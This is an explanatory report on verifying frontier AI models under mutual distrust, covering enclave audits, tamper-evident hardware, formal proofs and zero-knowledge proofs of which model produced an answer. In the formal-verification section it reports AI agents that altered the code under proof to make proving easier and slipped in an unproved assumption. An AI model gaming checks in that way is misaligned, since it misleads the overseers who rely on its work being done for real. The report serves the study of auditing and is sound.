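The joint report lists three gaps in the August test, and all of them left AVERI more dependent on Google.

The redaction check was incomplete. Gemini relies on Google's own versions of some operations, which are not in any public library, and replacing them would have taken more engineering work than the project could do. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Because the unchecked code was Google's, the risk was that AVERI's questions would not stay secret.

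Nobody outside Google could fully repeat the comparison of measurements either. The enclave ran Google's Confidential Space operating system. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so an independent group cannot produce an identical copy to confirm the measurement.

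The third gap is probably the most serious. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI learned what the enclave was running from the company whose model it was testing. Google also owned the building and the machines. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, which in this case was also the other party to the test.

The arrangement is clearly better than sending test questions to Google's public service if the concern is that the questions will end up in training data through ordinary logs or be read by a curious employee. But the test does not rule out the possibility that Google as a company would deceive its auditor. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports.

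A different host would reduce the auditor's risk. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft's and Nvidia's services checked the enclave, and neither company owned the model or the test. Anyone can run such a service, so an auditor could run its own. But if Google moved the test to another company's cloud, its own risk would rise, because it would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre with only the enclave to protect them. A host that neither side suspects would be better for both, and with the enclave they would have to trust it much less.

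### From the tested model to the model in use

None of the steps in the August procedure ties the weights in the enclave to the model that Google's customers use.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype designed to let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The prototype runs both the audit and everyday use of the model in enclaves, and publishes signed records that connect the two.

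In an optional first step, preparation, the developer loads its model into an enclave, which compresses the model and publishes a signed record containing both versions' fingerprints. Others can then accept the compressed version despite its different fingerprint, because the record shows that an approved compression program produced it from the original.

For the audit, the developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system, and produces a single overall result. It signs a record that binds this result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and the record goes into a public log.

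When a customer later uses the model, another enclave compares the fingerprint of the loaded weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, the customer's prompt, the answer and the audit result. This form of verifiable inference relies on trusted hardware, which zero-knowledge proofs try to avoid. A customer who received a harmful answer could take the record to a regulator as evidence that an audited model had produced the answer.

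The prototype was slow because its Amazon cloud enclaves ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, with its weights compressed to four bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Compressed model in an enclave | Uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Output per second (tokens, or word fragments) | 1.84 | 202 |
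| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Running the work in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as the GPU for the same output even without an enclave. The enclave multiplied the cost by a further 2.2, mainly because it required renting a larger machine.

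The signed compression record proves where the compressed model came from, but the accuracy figures show that a score for that version may not apply to the original. Compression may not account for all of the 7.5-percentage-point gap, since the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Still, an auditor would want to test the version that customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues had to trust Amazon as both the cloud company and the designer of the enclave hardware. They suggest repeating an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the secrets. Rival states fear leaks at least as much as false results, so for them the added risk could outweigh the benefit.

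### Models that need many chips

A trillion-weight model has two terabytes of weights, 25 times the memory of the H100 in the August test. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that enclaves are typically not yet practical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Amean Asad of Confidential AI spoke at the workshop about this problem and possible near-term ways around it, but the recap does not describe them.

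On a single chip, secrets can stay inside one protected memory. A model spread over many chips has to pass intermediate results between them for every word it produces. The user needs a valid report from every chip and has to know that the chips are exchanging data only with each other. The connections also need protection, especially between separate servers, and encrypting that traffic takes time. Even with encryption, the timing of messages could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues said in 2024 that this risk needed further research.

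Some AI chips do not fully support confidential computing. Anthropic's design for such chips puts a small trusted program, the loader, in an isolated virtual machine. Only the loader can decrypt data and pass it to the AI chip, and it accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the system can then change often without endangering the secrets. But Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, even though an enclave is meant to guard against those providers.

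Progress has been faster within a single server. In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves did not support more than one GPU. A year later, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, reported on a test with eight Nvidia H200s in confidential mode. They work on Tinfoil, the enclave platform that the test used, so they have an interest in good results. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, made the measurements with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion weights. Confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time for ordinary use of the model.

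The same test also covered tools for recording a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Auditors may want to record these because they can show problems that the model's answers do not. With the tools attached, confidential mode added about 33% to the running time.

The extra delay came from the link between the ordinary processor and the GPUs. The GPUs compute at close to full speed in confidential mode, but encryption slows every exchange with the processor. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token and replays them with a single command. The monitoring tools cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately, and encryption slows each one. Pour Demain tested this explanation on another model by turning off the replay without attaching the tools, and confidential mode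 again added about 33%.

These percentages compare confidential mode with the same set-up outside an enclave, so they understate how much deep inspection slows the model. On the second model, a run took 0.445 seconds with neither the tools nor confidential mode, 1.567 seconds with the tools alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. An audit of the model's internals would therefore take nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tools. That is probably acceptable for a test lasting a few days. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could use replay for the parts of the model that the auditor is not watching.

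Recording activations also makes the developer's secrets harder to protect, because the auditor then wants to export data about the model's internals. Pour Demain's design limits and monitors what leaves the enclave, but the two sides would have to agree on how much detail the auditor can export before it learns something valuable about the model.

Van der Veen has continued to work on these audits since AViD. He was on the programme for OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a meeting in Brussels on 16 November, to speak about the August test. His talk was paired with one by Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the Pour Demain research and has since joined OpenMined. The programme also listed a proposal for a European pilot and a discussion with staff from the European Commission's AI Office.

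The audit with real secrets on both sides used one GPU, and the speed test with a very large model used eight in a single server. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model would need at least two such servers, and more in practice because a running model also needs memory for users' conversations. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is encrypted clusters of many servers.

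## Can equipment be trusted when the other side has physical access to it?

When the operator of a data centre is the suspect, the verifier relies on a signed report from a machine the operator owns. A remote hacker has to find a flaw in the software, but the operator can also open the case, work for months unobserved and buy spare chips to practise on. An operator who obtained the chip's signing key could forge its reports.

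*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that ordinary enclaves may be enough for regulation inside one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its own hardware. For agreements between states, it proposes a stronger design in which a secure casing would surround each AI chip and a small processor beside it. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and sign a certificate if the work complied.

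### Casings, seals and cameras

The most direct defence against tampering is to keep people away from the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for entrances that stop one person from following another in, shielded racks, and AI chips that run only authorised code. These measures suit an owner protecting model weights from theft, but they help a foreign inspector much less, because the party under inspection controls access to the site.

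Detection means noticing tampering as it happens. The walls of a casing can contain a fine wire mesh, and a circuit inside can continuously measure the mesh's resistance, which changes if the mesh is cut. That change can trigger an alarm that erases the secret keys or permanently disables the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone disconnects the power. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

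Recording tampering doesn't stop it, but leaves evidence for a later visit. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras for this, and most data centres already have cameras. A seal needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's machines.

Suppose an operator has tampered with 5% of its machines and an inspector examines 60 at random. If the seals always show tampering, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the seals show it only half the time, the chance is still about 78%. But if the operator needs to tamper with only one machine out of 10,000, the inspector has a 0.6% chance of choosing it.

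Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough when checking what chips have already done, because a state that wants to appear compliant fears discovery. Discovery doesn't deter a state that is ready to break an agreement openly, so a binding promise about future use needs a casing that disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best casings available, at an unknown cost per device.

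AI chips are also harder to enclose than small security processors. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry the heat out of the enclosure without giving an intruder a way in. A casing around a whole rack is easier to design but makes repairs harder. If 2% of chips fail each year, a rack of 72 has a 77% chance of at least one failure in a year, and the operator then has to either open the casing or leave the broken chip inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips.

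### Electrical baselines

Shahin Tajik spoke at AViD about using the physical properties of AI hardware to detect tampering, even by states. Some of his published methods measure a circuit's power distribution network, which consists of the metal layers, wires and components that carry current from the circuit board to the chip.

The property they measure is impedance, the network's opposition to alternating current, which changes with the current's frequency. A simple stretch of the network behaves like a resistance *R*, an inductance *L* and a capacitance *C* in series. At frequency *f* its impedance is

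|*Z*| = √(*R*² + (2π*fL* − 1/(2π*fC*))²)

The impedance is lowest at *f*₀ = 1/(2π√(*LC*)). Since *L* and *C* depend on the shape, spacing and material of the parts, a physical change usually alters them. For example, if a change raises *C* by 2%, *f*₀ falls by about 1%. A real network has many low points, so a check can compare the whole impedance curve with an earlier one.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) applies this to packages that hold several small chips, called chiplets, on a shared base. One chiplet acts as the verifier. It switches circuits that draw a lot of power on and off at a series of frequencies, which makes the voltage fluctuate across the shared power network. It then compares the response with a stored measurement from a package known to be good. A clear difference suggests that someone has altered the base or a neighbouring chiplet.

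In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2022) tested whether a sensor on a chip could also detect changes outside the chip, in its package and on the circuit board. The sensor detected a measuring probe close to the package and light polishing of the package's surface. These are very small changes, but the abstract gives no detection or false alarm rates.

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, each checked once a day, sensors that wrongly raised the alarm once in 1,000 checks would produce 100 false alarms a day. Temperature and age affect a circuit's electrical properties, so a threshold strict enough to catch small changes may also raise the alarm in response to normal wear or a change in temperature.

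Another limitation is that someone has to make the golden measurement on hardware known to be sound. *Parasitic Circus* (Safa, Schaumont and Tajik, 2024) examined whether circuit boards could be checked without one. The verifier also has to trust the sensor, which sits inside the suspect's machine and could itself be attacked.

### From design to data centre

If someone alters a chip before the first measurement, the alteration becomes part of the baseline. Quintus Kilbourn's talk at AViD covered this earlier stage, the supply chain for confidential-computing hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users of a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, have to trust both the chip maker's secret design and the factory to follow it. They have to trust more people as the chip moves towards the data centre.

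| Stage | What the verifier has to trust | What a public design would change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The maker's claims about a secret design | Outsiders could look for flaws and back doors |
| Manufacture | The factory built the design and added nothing | Inspectors would know what a correct chip looks like |
| Secret keys | The maker kept no copies and certified only genuine chips | Almost nothing |
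| Assembly and delivery | Nobody swapped or altered parts | Inspectors could recognise some substitutions |
| Data centre | The operator has left the machine alone | Almost nothing |

Kilbourn's employer, Flashbots, makes products that rely heavily on enclaves. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* calls for much better security than commercial enclaves offer and describes a fully open enclave as a flagship project that will take time. Kilbourn is also building open chips at Project Sovereign, according to Foresight Institute's *Quintus Kilbourn*. The project aims to let users confirm for themselves that a chip runs as intended.

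Even with a published design, users need to know that their chip matches it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing the scans with the public design. But *Silicon Echoes* (Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) notes that the inspection methods that detect alterations most confidently are slow, expensive and destructive. A chip destroyed by scanning can't be installed, so these scans provide evidence about the batch it came from. Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and guard the remaining chips until installation.

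Petrie and Aarne offer two alternatives. One is to use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may be easier to inspect, and the user can vary the configuration so that a flaw planted at the factory is less likely to work. The other is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the answer that at least two give. However, adding processors also adds risk, because a single compromised one might be able to sabotage the AI chip.

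All of this is more realistic for a small checking device than for an AI chip, whose full design is a trade secret. *AViD Workshop 2026* raises the possibility of open sensor designs, which would let an operator see that a sensor cannot send out more information than both sides agreed. An external device can also be in use sooner than checking hardware built into AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if chip makers began building in such hardware, the new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

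### What a proof covers

Even an honestly made device can contain mistakes. Adam Chlipala argued at AViD that cheaper formal verification could help eliminate them from software and hardware.

Consider a device that adds up the computing a cluster has used and reports only whether the total is over an agreed limit *L*. Its specification is a mathematical statement of what it should do. For every possible series of readings *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, it reports "over" exactly when

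*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > *L*

A proof covers every possible series of readings, while tests can try only some of them. Suppose the engineer stored the total in a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after 4,294,967,295. The statement would be false for some series of readings, and nobody could complete the proof without fixing the counter or restricting the readings.

People make mistakes in long proofs, so engineers write them for a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a program that checks every step against a small set of logical rules. A reader can then accept the proof without following it or trusting its author, whether human or AI. But the reader still has to trust the proof assistant, decide whether the theorem expresses the intended property, and accept the theorem's assumptions about the surrounding hardware.

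Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give a detailed example in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small Unix operating system of 6,657 lines used in teaching. Their main theorem describes what a user can see on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the only possible response is "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. This holds however several processor cores' work overlaps, and even if the power fails and the system restarts. The theorem applies to the compiled program, so the reader does not have to trust the compiler.

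The theorem guarantees that any output the system produces is allowed, but not that the system will produce output. It also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets, and it assumes that a mathematical model of the processor is correct. To test the model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared it with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor.

They found 13 bugs, including one in the standard processor model. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took two people 102 days, or about 0.6 person-years. By comparison, the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the saving, because the theorems are different and the 0.6 figure leaves out the cost of running the agents.

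Expert work remained essential. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the main abstractions themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. On a difficult part of the file system, one agent changed the operating system's code to make the proof easier. On another attempt, an agent added an unproved assumption, which the researchers caught because they had set up an automatic report of every assumption behind the main theorem.

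Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to 180 million lines. Nobody could read that much, which is acceptable only because a machine checks the proofs.

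### Would cheaper proofs remove most vulnerabilities?

Rob McHenry of DARPA, the US military's research agency, has argued that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* repeats the claim approvingly, though the company sells verification work.

For software, there is a good argument for the claim. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, points out that even a modest theorem can rule out the most common vulnerabilities. His example is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. An engineer might prove that it returns the shortest path, or merely that it returns a list of points in the network. If an attacker could make the program overwrite its own memory, both theorems would be false,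 so proving either one rules out that attack.

A test of a compression library supports him. AI agents had written the library and proved parts of it correct, and another agent then spent a weekend trying to break it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the library's own code after more than 105 million automated attempts. The agent did find two bugs elsewhere, one in a file reader that nobody had verified and one in the software that runs every Lean program.

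Those bugs lay outside the proofs, but a proof can also succeed when its specification is wrong. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that their crash-recovery theorem was meaningless. It assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, so there was nothing to recover. An agent had noted the problem in a long document that neither researcher had fully read. *Pre-QED* (2026) makes the same point about large-scale verification, where existing projects either need experts to write specifications or reuse the programs that developers wrote for automated testing. Reuse takes little work, but those programs may not cover every legitimate way to use a library.

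Proofs that take less work help with this problem, because engineers can try a specification, see where the proof fails and revise it. But someone still has to decide what the specification should include. For the device that counts computing, a rival state would care most that it reveals nothing beyond "over" or "not over". The xv6 theorem does not cover this kind of secrecy. Neither does the addition formula, since a device could give the right answer and still leak information through the time it took.

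Chlipala discusses Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let attackers learn secrets from timing. He proposes including time in the specification and proving the hardware and software correct together. That would close some of the gap, and AI companies have begun to apply proofs to hardware designs as well. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic is using its AI agent Aristotle to verify both hardware and software.

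A proof about a design applies to a chip only if the chip matches the design. An operator who alters the chip can make the proof irrelevant without finding a mistake in it. McHenry's claim is therefore plausible for the software in a small checking device, if experts choose the specification carefully. As software flaws become rarer, a state that wants to cheat has more reason to attack the hardware, so the casing and supply chain become more important.

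## Can a cryptographic proof show which model gave an answer?

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the machine that produced it, so the proof does not require a tamper-proof casing or an honest chip maker. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the idea that such proofs could show which version of a model is running drew considerable attention at AViD. The enclave test of Gemini did not establish which version was running.

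A provider can cut its costs by switching to a smaller or compressed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists skipping layers, shortening the context (the text the model takes into account), reducing the amount of reasoning, and reusing stored answers to similar questions.

Developers also want this evidence for themselves, since an employee or a hacker could tamper with a model in use. By the time of the workshop, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would make each output "attributable to a specific set of model weights". In November 2026 it released a prototype called FlashProve, which can generate proofs for a model with 400 billion weights but uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference.

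### From weights to proof

A zero-knowledge proof of inference takes four steps.

1. The developer commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. The developer runs the model on a user's prompt and keeps a trace, a record of the intermediate values in every layer.
3. The developer's software commits to the trace and produces a proof that each layer's values follow from the previous layer's values and the committed weights.
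4. The user's software checks the proof against the published commitment, the prompt and the answer.

The developer later has to reveal small pieces of the committed data and show that they belong to it, which a single hash of all the weights would not allow. Many systems therefore use a Merkle tree, which hashes the data in small blocks and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With a billion blocks, the developer can show that one belongs to the tree by revealing it and about 30 hashes.

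Cryptographers want four properties from such a system. An honest prover can convince the verifier (completeness), and a dishonest one almost never can (soundness). The verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals (zero knowledge). Checking takes much less work than running the model (succinctness). A proof with these properties that the prover can send as a single file is called a zkSNARK.

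### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest prover claims that the product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The verifier could multiply *A* by *B*, but there is a cheaper check, known as Freivalds' algorithm. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (2, 3), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

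*Br* = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)

*A*(*Br*) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)

*Cr* = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239)

The results differ, so *C* is wrong. Computing the full product of two square matrices with *n* rows takes about *n*³ multiplications, while the check takes about 3*n*². When *n* is 8,192, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications.

The error in this example goes undetected only if the second number in *r* is 0. More generally, an error of (*d*₁, *d*₂) in a row of *C* goes undetected only if *d*₁*r*₁ + *d*₂*r*₂ = 0. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. If *d*₂ is not zero, for any choice of *r*₁ exactly one of the *p* possible values of *r*₂ satisfies the equation. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most 1/*p*, and the same limit applies to larger matrices.

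*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. If the system drew its random numbers from a set of that size, a false proof would have about one chance in 2.1 billion of passing, and a cheating prover could try billions of variations on its own computer until one passed. Sable therefore draws its random numbers from a larger set with about 2¹²⁴ members.

The prover must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew *r* would be (2, 3), it could claim the second row was (46, 48), since 46·2 + 48·3 is also 236. When a proof is a single file, no verifier is present to choose *r* after the prover commits, so the prover computes *r* by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Any change to *C* then also changes *r*.

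Another drawback of this check is that the verifier reads both matrices, one of which may hold the secret weights. Sable and several other systems use a related method called sumcheck. It first uses random vectors to reduce the matrix product to a single claim, for instance that 8,192 terms add up to *T*. Numbering the terms takes 13 binary digits, so the prover can treat the terms as values of a function of 13 variables, each 0 or 1. In the first round, the prover sums over 12 of the variables and sends the result as a short polynomial *g*(*X*) in the remaining one. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *T*, picks a random number *s*, and asks the prover to justify the value of *g*(*s*), which is a sum of half as many terms.

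After 13 rounds, the claim depends on one number computed from each matrix. The prover shows that these numbers agree with its commitments. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks so that the numbers reveal nothing about the weights.

### Rounding, softmax and lookup tables

Working modulo a prime *p* makes cheating possible, because a total that is wrong by exactly *p* looks correct. In Solberg's example, the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, not far below Sable's prime of about 2³¹. The proof must therefore show that every intermediate total stays within limits.

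Matrix products need only addition and multiplication, which sumcheck handles well. Other parts of a model do not fit so easily. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ into shares that add up to 1:

share of item *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ))

Neither the exponential function nor rounding has a short exact formula in additions and multiplications. Proof systems instead use a lookup table that lists every permitted input with its rounded output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses 16-bit inputs, so its table has 65,536 rows. The prover then has to show that every input-output pair it used is a row of the table.

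A common method, LogUp, checks all the pairs together. It encodes the pairs as numbers *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and the table's rows as *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ. The prover declares how often it used each row, *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, and the verifier picks a random α. The proof then shows that

1/(α − *f*₁) + … + 1/(α − *f*ₙ) = *m*₁/(α − *t*₁) + … + *m*ₖ/(α − *t*ₖ)

A pair that is not in the table adds a fraction to the left side that the right side cannot match, except with a very unlikely choice of α. The one loophole is that a false pair used exactly *p* times disappears from the sum, because *p* equals 0 in this arithmetic. Solberg had to close it because running a 32-billion-weight model on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*. Sable splits the lookups into groups of fewer than *p* and checks each group separately.

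Proving the whole model at once can also take too much memory. Wang estimates that even the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, would need more than a billion constraints, the equations that a proof has to satisfy. NanoZK therefore proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments, so the values leaving one layer have to be the values entering the next.

### An hour per token, then 1.5 seconds

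In his AViD talk, Bing-Jyue Chen reported that his group can now prove one token of GPT-2's output in 1.5 seconds. Three years earlier, it took 3,600 seconds, or 2,400 times as long. Chen credits his group's recent work with a tenfold improvement over the previous best system.

He gave three main reasons for the recent gain. First, a compiler translates the model's linear operations, including matrix products and parts of attention, into a single type of constraint that the prover handles efficiently. Second, for softmax and similar functions, the prover exploits regularities in the lookup table, so its work grows more slowly than the table. For example, because exp(*a* + *b*) = exp(*a*) · exp(*b*), a prover could split a 16-bit input in half and use two tables of 256 rows instead of one of 65,536. Third, the engineering is better, with proofs produced in batches and in parallel.

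The organisers of AViD conclude that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Results on GPT-2 are weak evidence for this, because that model dates from 2019 and is thousands of times smaller than one with a trillion weights.

Two weeks after the workshop, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reported proving speeds of 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, or about 0.34 seconds per token, and 86 a minute for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute. These speeds are only roughly comparable with Chen's, since the two papers may have used different hardware.

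DeepProve covers every token of an answer without proving the generation process step by step. A model generates 200 tokens in 200 successive runs, since each token depends on the ones before it. But once the answer exists, the model can compute in one pass over the whole text which token it would have chosen at each position. Engineers call this pass prefill, because services use it to read a prompt before they start answering. FlashProve also works on finished text.

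### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* appeared on 2 November 2026. Its first author is Roy Rinberg, who spoke at AViD about checking answers by rerunning the model and has since joined Anthropic. The other authors include researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the proof company StarkWare.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta. It is a mixture of experts: many of its layers contain a large set of specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router picks one of 128 experts, and one further expert always runs, so about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active at a time. FlashProve proves the computations of only the experts that ran (孙, 2026, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*). The proof also shows that the router chose correctly, without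 revealing which experts it chose.

Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and a user downloads roughly 6.5 megabytes once. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, which gives the same total at 24 requests per batch. The limit presumably exists because each batch uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. One GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit, but 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days. The provider would then have to make a new commitment.

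Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens. On one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, a single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request and 110 tokens a second. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, but according to FlashProve's performance guide, batches of that size are unreliable on GPUs with this much memory. The main computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of memory, because the weights do not fit on the GPU and have to pass through it in segments.

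A proof is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The verifier needs no GPU and no access to the weights.

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts all the text in each request, including the user's prompt. By default, a proof checks only one output token, the one after the 1,024-token text, and shows that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. A batch of 24 therefore yields 24 checked tokens in 223 seconds. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply in about the same time, at a rate of 39.1 reply tokens a second, but Solberg notes that this option uses a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice.

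FlashProve does not check sampling either. Services often choose at random among a model's more likely tokens, which makes answers more varied, and a dishonest provider could interfere with that choice. A provider could also cut an answer short, because FlashProve would accept the shortened answer as complete. Solberg has built a competing system that checks both, but readers can confirm these design differences for themselves.

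#### How far do the formal proofs go?

Claude helped to build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote Lean proofs of the key security guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

The team also wrote two versions of the verifier. The Lean version is slow but provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ version is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version is correct but does not prove it. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them.

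The prover has not been formally verified, which matters more to the developer than to users. If the verifier is sound, a faulty prover can fail to produce a valid proof, but it cannot make the verifier accept a false one. However, the prover also adds the random masks that keep the weights secret. If it adds them incorrectly, valid proofs could leak information about the weights.

### What would it cost to prove 1% of the traffic?

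Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time for the same requests, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

If a service runs on 1,000 GPUs, proving every request would take another 72,000 to 94,000. Proving 1% of requests would take another 720 to 940, nearly doubling the hardware. Proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9%.

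The baseline in this comparison is prefill, the fast single pass over existing text. A real service also generates replies one token at a time, which takes more GPU time per token, so the relative increase in its total GPU time would probably be smaller. Sable's measured overhead is lower, at 41 to 50 times, but Solberg compared it with Sable's own program for running the model, and a more efficient program would have made the ratio higher.

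Comparisons with older proof systems need similar care. According to Constantin, Anthropic's announcement cites a proof that took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens as the only earlier proof of the same model. VerInf, an open-source system, produced that proof on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer much less powerful than a server with an H100. 孙 points out that the two tests also involved different tasks. Proof size is a more informative comparison because it does not depend on the speed of the machine. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and FlashProve's was about 19 megabytes.

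| | DeepProve | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Tokens proved per second | 1.4 | 110 | 44 |
| Time to check a proof | 1 to 3.7 seconds | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
| Output covered | Every generated token | One token by default | Every generated token, with sampling |

An auditor may need proofs for far less than 1% of the traffic. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, and the auditor demands proofs of *k* answers chosen at random. The chance of choosing at least one answer from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 95% when *k* is 300, regardless of the size of the service. One H100 could prove 300 answers in about 48 minutes, which would cost less than $3 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

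The provider has to commit to its record of the answers before the auditor chooses which ones to check, or it could replace the false ones. It also has to be able to prove its honest answers, since otherwise a missing proof would be little evidence that an answer was false.

### Is the model in the proof the model in use?

Song's main objection to FlashProve is that it proves a different version of the model from the one a service normally runs. GPUs usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so FlashProve converts the model to integers, starting from a version that already stores each weight in four bits.

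Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original ranked different next tokens highest at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of Wikipedia text. At these rates, if an honest provider served the original and proved the integer version, about 20 to 28 of the auditor's 300 proofs would fail. A provider that cheated on 1% of its answers would add only about three failures. The looser test for whole replies should reduce failures by honest providers, but it may let more false answers through.

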